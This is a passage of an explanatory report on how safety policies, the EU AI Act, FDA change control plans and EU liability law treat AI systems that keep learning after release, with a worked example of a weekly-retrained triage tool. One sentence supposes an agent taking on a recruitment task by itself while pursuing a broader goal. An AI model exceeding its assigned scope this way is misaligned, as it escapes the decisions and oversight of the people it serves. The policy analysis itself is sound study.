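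Suppose the model's abilities stay the same, but it refuses 80% of dangerous requests instead of 98%. The companies' triggers for released models depend mostly on capability, so they might not evaluate this decline until the next scheduled review. The Code handles this case better, since a material change in propensities is enough to trigger a new assessment. But it requires a full assessment before release, which is unworkable if the assessment takes three weeks and the next update is due in five hours. A developer could instead release the updates as a lot and fully assess the lot's stated limits before the first update, though the Code doesn't set out such a procedure.

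### Compute as a measure of change

Developers used to put a number on change. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements from post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. OpenAI's 2023 framework used a twofold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's 2024 version aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. In outline, effective compute is

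$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times A,$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and $A$ is the efficiency of the training methods. A developer that doubles both has quadrupled its effective compute.

Counting operations alone would almost never flag a system that learns in small steps. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on a billion tokens per update therefore uses about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations each time. If its original training took $10^{25}$, it would need 50,000 updates to quadruple the total, which would take 28 years at one every five hours. Generating answers for the model to learn from would add to the count, but hardly enough to make the trigger useful. (The European Commission still relies on a compute threshold in deciding when a modified model has a new provider.)

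Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the operation count is a weak measure of change for ordinary releases too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says that figure includes post-training, though a commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but the evidence above suggests that a model can change a great deal without using more of it.

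Effective compute is meant to account for this through $A$. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer that never bought another chip would reach a fourfold increase after

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 6} \approx 0.77 \text{ years},$$

or about nine months. The difficulty is that nobody can read $A$ off a meter. Developers estimate it from how well models perform, so they have to test the model's capabilities anyway.

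Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training, is another candidate. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November that developers use it to help pace their progress. Kaplan objects that it misses what happens in post-training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, of 0.902 to 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. The objection is even stronger for a loop like Cursor's, which applies reinforcement learning to a model that has finished pretraining, so the model's pretraining loss wouldn't change at all.

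Evaluating on a fixed schedule is simpler, but the same interval can cover very different amounts of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithmic loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. On this measure, a developer that evaluates every six months now allows as much change between evaluations as used to take three and a half years.

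### How much discretion developers need

Developers have good reasons for wanting discretion over when to evaluate a changed model again. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company found that this led teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. Anthropic (2026) also admits that it once finished an evaluation three days late because its teams were refining how they drew out the model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. If a model changed every five hours and each update required a three-week evaluation, the developer would have to run about 100 evaluations at once, most of them on trivial changes. The requirement would also delay urgent security fixes.

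These are good arguments against fully evaluating every change, but much weaker ones against measuring every change, since automated tests are cheap to run. The people who decide whether an update is significant usually also want to release it, and they can be wrong in good faith, as OpenAI was when it expected its GPT-4o update to have a subtle effect. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as that policy's fundamental design principle. The drawback is that outsiders can hardly show that a company broke a rule about "significant" changes if it never defined the term. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the new policy as more transparent but still largely reliant on self-reporting.

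A developer could keep most of its discretion and still commit to running a full evaluation when certain numerical thresholds are reached, such as a set change in capabilities or refusals, or a set number of updates. A new tool with serious consequences would also trigger one. The developer could still dismiss a particular trigger as a false alarm, but it would have to record who decided this and why.

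Outsiders could check those records if they had access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, along with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to notice a long run of small updates that never reached a public report.

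*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. How much such a pause restrains a developer depends on which models the developer counts as new. A company that treated every retrained checkpoint as an update to an old model could keep its promise while its public model gradually became more advanced than the ones it was holding back.

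## When the law treats a changed system as a new one

Developers are not always free to decide which models count as new. The European Union's AI Act and the US rules for medical devices require makers to have a product reassessed after some changes, regardless of what they call the result. Both exempt changes that the maker described and justified beforehand. Separate liability laws determine who pays if a changed system injures someone.

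### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or sorts emergency patients. Before selling one, the provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Some providers carry out the assessment themselves, while others need an outside body to do it.

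Article 3(23) of the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a "substantial modification" as a change that meets all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the system has gone on sale or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

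A substantially modified system legally counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. If a customer makes the change, the customer becomes the modified system's provider, with a provider's duties. The new assessment can be narrower than the original. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank that studies regulation, notes that general EU product guidance doesn't require repeating tests of aspects the change didn't affect.

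Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Annex IV says this documentation must describe in detail the changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant as it changes.

The European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A loop like Cursor's, in which the company tests each checkpoint before releasing it, might not count as automatic. This probably matters little, because a planned change already falls outside the definition of a substantial modification.

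It is less clear how precisely a provider must determine a change in advance. A provider can't specify a system's future weights, so it has to describe limits on how the system may change. CERRE reads the exemption this way, and holds that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A provider that wrote only "the model will improve with use" should not qualify, since an assessor would have nothing to check. But the Act contains no numerical limits, and a provider that sets broad limits will need fewer reassessments later.

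The preamble's wording is also looser than the definition's. Under Recital 128, a change counts if it "may affect" compliance, while Article 3(23) requires that it does affect it. Almost any retraining may affect accuracy, so the recital's wording would cover most updates until the provider had tested them. The article should prevail, because a recital only helps courts interpret the law.

Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs for its later learning. Suppose a hospital's triage tool underrates chest pain in women. Those women get fewer tests, so the hospital records fewer of their heart attacks, and a model retrained on these records will underrate women's chest pain even more. Providers must design learning systems to remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must mitigate any loops that remain.

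Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify a substantial modification. It does not list what a manifest must contain, so a provider may be able to keep a lawful log that doesn't identify the exact weights, prompt and documents used to produce a particular answer. Providers and the organisations that use their systems must keep the logs for at least six months.

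### New dates and missing guidelines

None of these high-risk rules apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and emergency triage;
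- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect for its type of system is generally exempt from them until someone makes significant changes to its design. This gives providers a reason to launch early and to describe their later updates as minor.

Companies that follow the official standards will be presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, on quality management. *Article 96*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. These were still forthcoming in June 2026, and no draft appears to have come out since.

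### What counts as a routine update

CERRE published its paper to influence those guidelines. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series, though the author, Daniel Schnurr, is solely responsible for the content.) One of its examples is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using the tool to judge employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses videos, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

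- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts performance between demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off score, using a setting that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

Lowering the cut-off changes who gets an interview, even though it involves no new code or training data. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and don't qualify, as existing EU guidance on medical software does, and that they add numerical thresholds where feasible. He also wants them to distinguish between changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the human oversight, since any of these can alter the risk.

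Schnurr wants to keep routine updates outside the rule, because a very broad reading would discourage companies from improving their systems. He suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, and weigh their benefit against the extra burden. The case for these checks is stronger than he implies, because losses that are each too small to count as substantial can add up to a large one. The Act's wording supports comparing the system's current state with the version originally assessed, because its definition refers to the *initial* conformity assessment.

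In another of the paper's examples, a hospital uses several AI systems. System A estimates each patient's surgical risk, and System C uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. A's provider recalibrates it, as planned in advance, which improves its estimates for elderly patients. But C's provider tested C with the old estimates, so C may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, and it is unclear who should have tested them together.

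The rule also works poorly for general-purpose assistants, because they have no initial conformity assessment to measure changes against. Staff in a personnel department may begin by asking an assistant to summarise CVs and end up asking it to compare candidates, without anyone deciding to use it for recruitment. An agent might also take on such a task by itself while pursuing a broader goal.

Live testing raises a similar problem. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If a provider shows an updated high-risk system to 5% of its users, this could count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. Schnurr thinks the guidelines should settle which, and an operator whose system learns from live feedback would need an answer before the first update.

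### Modifying someone else's model

Companies that modify a general-purpose model are subject to a separate test. They become providers of the modified model if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer an indicative threshold, which is that the modification used at least a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

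$$C_{\text{modification}} \ge \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}.$$

According to *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), the new provider's obligations cover only the modification. For most models, these obligations are mainly to keep technical documentation and summaries. The Commission deliberately set the threshold high and expects few companies to reach it.

For the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights, whose original training took $10^{25}$ operations, the threshold is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. If regulators add updates together, a company making the same billion-token updates every five hours would reach the threshold after about 5,600 updates, which would take more than three years. Fine-tuning the model on 10,000 harmful examples of 500 tokens each could do far more damage, but would take only about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, a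 millionth of the threshold.

Endal and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, and add that a modifier often can't find out how much computing the original took. The AI Office has acknowledged these limitations. Because the threshold is only indicative, a small but dangerous modification could still make a company the provider. The high threshold benefits many small businesses by sparing them paperwork, but for uses that aren't high-risk, it may leave nobody responsible for documenting how a modification changed the model.

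Prompts and retrieval stores require no training. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells chatbots under its own brand. The chatbots use GPT-4 with custom prompts and access to customers' documents. The company concluded that it was not the provider of a general-purpose model because it had hardly changed the model's risk. Under this reading, a system could learn a great deal through its memory without counting as a modified model.

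California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses a computing threshold. It applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including operations the developer uses to fine-tune or otherwise materially modify an earlier model. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one.

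SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. Developers therefore still make the decision, but outsiders can compare their stated method with what they do in practice. The law's compute threshold may exclude some leading models, including most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

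In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) expects continual learning to weaken such thresholds further. He points out that computing power is a proxy for a model's abilities at the end of training, and that a model that learns from its user can gain abilities afterwards. There could eventually be at least as many different models as users, which he thinks might end regulation based on models.

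### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for certain changes in advance. The idea dates from the 2019 proposal that Feng and colleagues tested in their simulations, and Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022.

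The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write a plan for a device that uses AI. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 with the same main parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set in advance.
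- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific, testable changes, all within the device's intended use. One of its hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained model that meets both conditions needs no new application. If the manufacturer finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this, it has to apply again, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

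Under the protocol, the manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This combines the Baseline and Reset policies from Feng and colleagues' simulations, so it limits the total decline from the original but doesn't fully protect later improvements. If an update fails its tests for a reason connected with the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the update.

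Each plan has its own title and version number, which the FDA cites in its letter of authorisation. Changing the plan generally requires a new application. The device's labelling should describe the version users have. When a manufacturer applies for a change outside the plan, it summarises the updates it has already made, but the FDA doesn't intend to review them again.

Many manufacturers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, a competitor must compare its product with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The competitor can use a later version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a new application. This limits bio-creep from one company's product to the next.

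The description must specify whether software will install the changes automatically or people will be involved, how often they will occur, and whether they will be the same at every site. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, but it warns that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them and discuss them with the agency early. For site-specific updates, the plan must describe the local conditions that justify a change.

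In the FDA's example of a local update, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings so that it works better for patients with a particular condition at certain sites. If the manufacturer follows the protocol, it can install the new model at those sites without a new application. But it needs a new application if it has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the protocol's, even though the plan lists the change itself.

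If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device will generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized. The reissued guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide when they need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

There is little evidence on how manufacturers use these plans, which are voluntary. Some had begun to use them by January 2025, when officials said in a webinar, transcribed in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), that most of the applications with plans they had reviewed were for devices that use machine learning. A month earlier, the trade publication Healthcare Dive had reported that the AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not adapt over time. The early plans were presumably for occasional updates by the manufacturer, like those in the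 FDA's examples, so they provide little evidence on whether such plans would work for a device that changes every few hours.

### Liability for what a product learns

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and software counts as a product.

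The EU's 1985 product liability directive let a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product left its hands. This defence could have protected the manufacturer of a system that was safe when sold but learned something dangerous six months later. Under the directive that replaces it, the defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Control includes being able to supply updates, and authorising or consenting to changes that others make.

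A court judging whether a product is defective must also consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects it. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Someone else is treated as the manufacturer if they substantially modify the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into service. The directive uses the threshold for substantial modification in product safety law where there is one, so the AI Act's definition should apply to high-risk systems.

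Claimants can ask a court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes their case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that they have shown to be likely. A manufacturer may rebut the presumption, but that will be hard if it has deleted the checkpoint that was running when the harm occurred.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination alone, which is the harm in an example from Wilf-Townsend's essay. In the example, a developer takes effective precautions to stop its general-purpose model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. The resulting tool learns from an insurance agent's work and, without anyone intending it, begins to discriminate illegally against clients.

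Wilf-Townsend doesn't choose among the three. The agent's use caused the change, but the agent probably understands the risk least. The developer has the most expertise but no longer controls what the model becomes. With conventional models, the same laboratories usually have both the expertise and the control, which makes them obvious targets for regulation. Continual learning could leave expertise and control with different parties.

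The software company seems the best candidate to hold responsible in this example. It knew that the tool would serve insurers, it could have tested for discrimination in that setting, and it sold a product that learned from its users. Its responsibility would be smaller if the developer had supplied the learning mechanism without a way to limit it. A manifest and a lineage log could show when the discrimination began and which data came before it, but how to divide the cost depends on contracts and national law. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

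### A triage tool that retrains every week

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that sorts adult emergency patients by urgency, and a hospital in the EU starts using it on 3 January 2028. Each week the company retrains the hospital's copy on recent visits, then tests and installs it. The original version recognises 95% of critical patients. In its conformity assessment, the company declared that this figure may fall by at most 2 percentage points, both overall and for patients over 75.

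Annex III lists emergency triage, so the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply. The tool would probably also count as a medical device, a category to which the later date of August 2028 applies. The table compares the likely treatment of various changes under the Act with their treatment in the United States if the company had an FDA plan with the same terms.

| Change | EU AI Act | FDA plan |
|---|---|---|
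| Weekly retraining on the same kinds of data, with results within the limits | Exempt | No new application |
| A lower alarm threshold for this hospital, within a declared range | Exempt if the assessment included the range | No new application if the plan describes the local conditions |
| Readings from a new brand of blood pressure monitor | Exempt if planned and tested | No new application if the monitor meets the plan's specifications |
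| Recognition of critical patients over 75 falls by 7 points | Probably a substantial modification if released | The company must not release it |
| A different definition of "critical" for scoring the tests | Depends on what the company had assessed | Probably a new application |
| Use with children | New assessment | New application |
| A new feature that predicts who will deteriorate overnight | New assessment, unless the company planned and assessed it | New application |

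The declared limit is harder to check than to write. If the hospital sees 60 critical patients a week and the old and new versions disagree on 4% of them, the company needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.84}{0.02}\right)^2 \times 0.04 \approx 620$$

critical patients for an 80% chance of showing that an equally good update has lost less than 2 points. That is ten weeks' worth, and the number over 75 will be smaller still. The company could test on the last ten weeks' patients if it kept them out of training, but the model would then never learn from the newest cases, and each update would face mostly the same test as the one before. Patients from other hospitals would supply enough data, but they may differ from this hospital's patients, and those differences are the reason for having a local version. A monthly update would be easier to justify.

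### Who answers for harm in week 30

In the last week of July 2028, the tool classifies a 78-year-old man with sepsis as non-urgent. He waits four hours and dies. The log records which checkpoint rated him, and investigators run his record through both that checkpoint and the original version.

They might find that the original version would have recognised the sepsis, and that the week-29 update lowered the recognition rate among patients over 75 to 88%. If the company released the update without checking how it performed in that age group, it will very probably be liable. It can't defend itself by arguing that the tool was safe in January, because it installed the update itself. If the update also broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court will presume that the product was defective.

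The outcome is less certain if the tool was within its limits. A tool that recognises 95% of critical patients misses one in twenty, and this man may have been one of them. The company could argue that nobody can expect a perfect tool. His family could reply that the limits were too loose, or that the company should have warned doctors how often sepsis looks mild in older patients. Complying with the AI Act would help the company but wouldn't guarantee a win, because the directive requires the safety that people are entitled to expect.

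Suppose instead that the hospital had retrained the tool with its own software, against the company's instructions. If this was a substantial modification, the hospital would become the provider under the AI Act and might count as the manufacturer under the directive. If the company had supplied the retraining feature and encouraged hospitals to use it, the change would probably still be within the company's control.

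More than one party can be liable. If a defective component from another supplier caused the error, the family can claim from that supplier as well as from the company. If a nurse also ignored obvious symptoms, the hospital may be liable for negligence under national law. The hospital's liability doesn't reduce what the company owes the family, though the company may be able to recover part of it from the hospital.

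The result also depends on the dates. If the hospital had started using the tool in January 2027, week 30 would have fallen in July 2027, when the new liability rules applied but the AI Act's high-risk rules did not. The family could still have claimed for a defective product but could not have relied on a breach of the high-risk rules.

In the United States, state law would mostly govern the claim. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that FDA approval of a device through the strictest route blocks many such claims. Claims usually survive if the FDA cleared the device by comparing it with an existing one.

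The investigation also depends on how long the company and the hospital keep their records. If the fault entered in week 2 and grew slowly, the investigators will want logs from January, but the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping those logs ended in week 28. Medical record laws may require the hospital to keep patient files longer, but those files won't necessarily show which version of the tool rated each patient.
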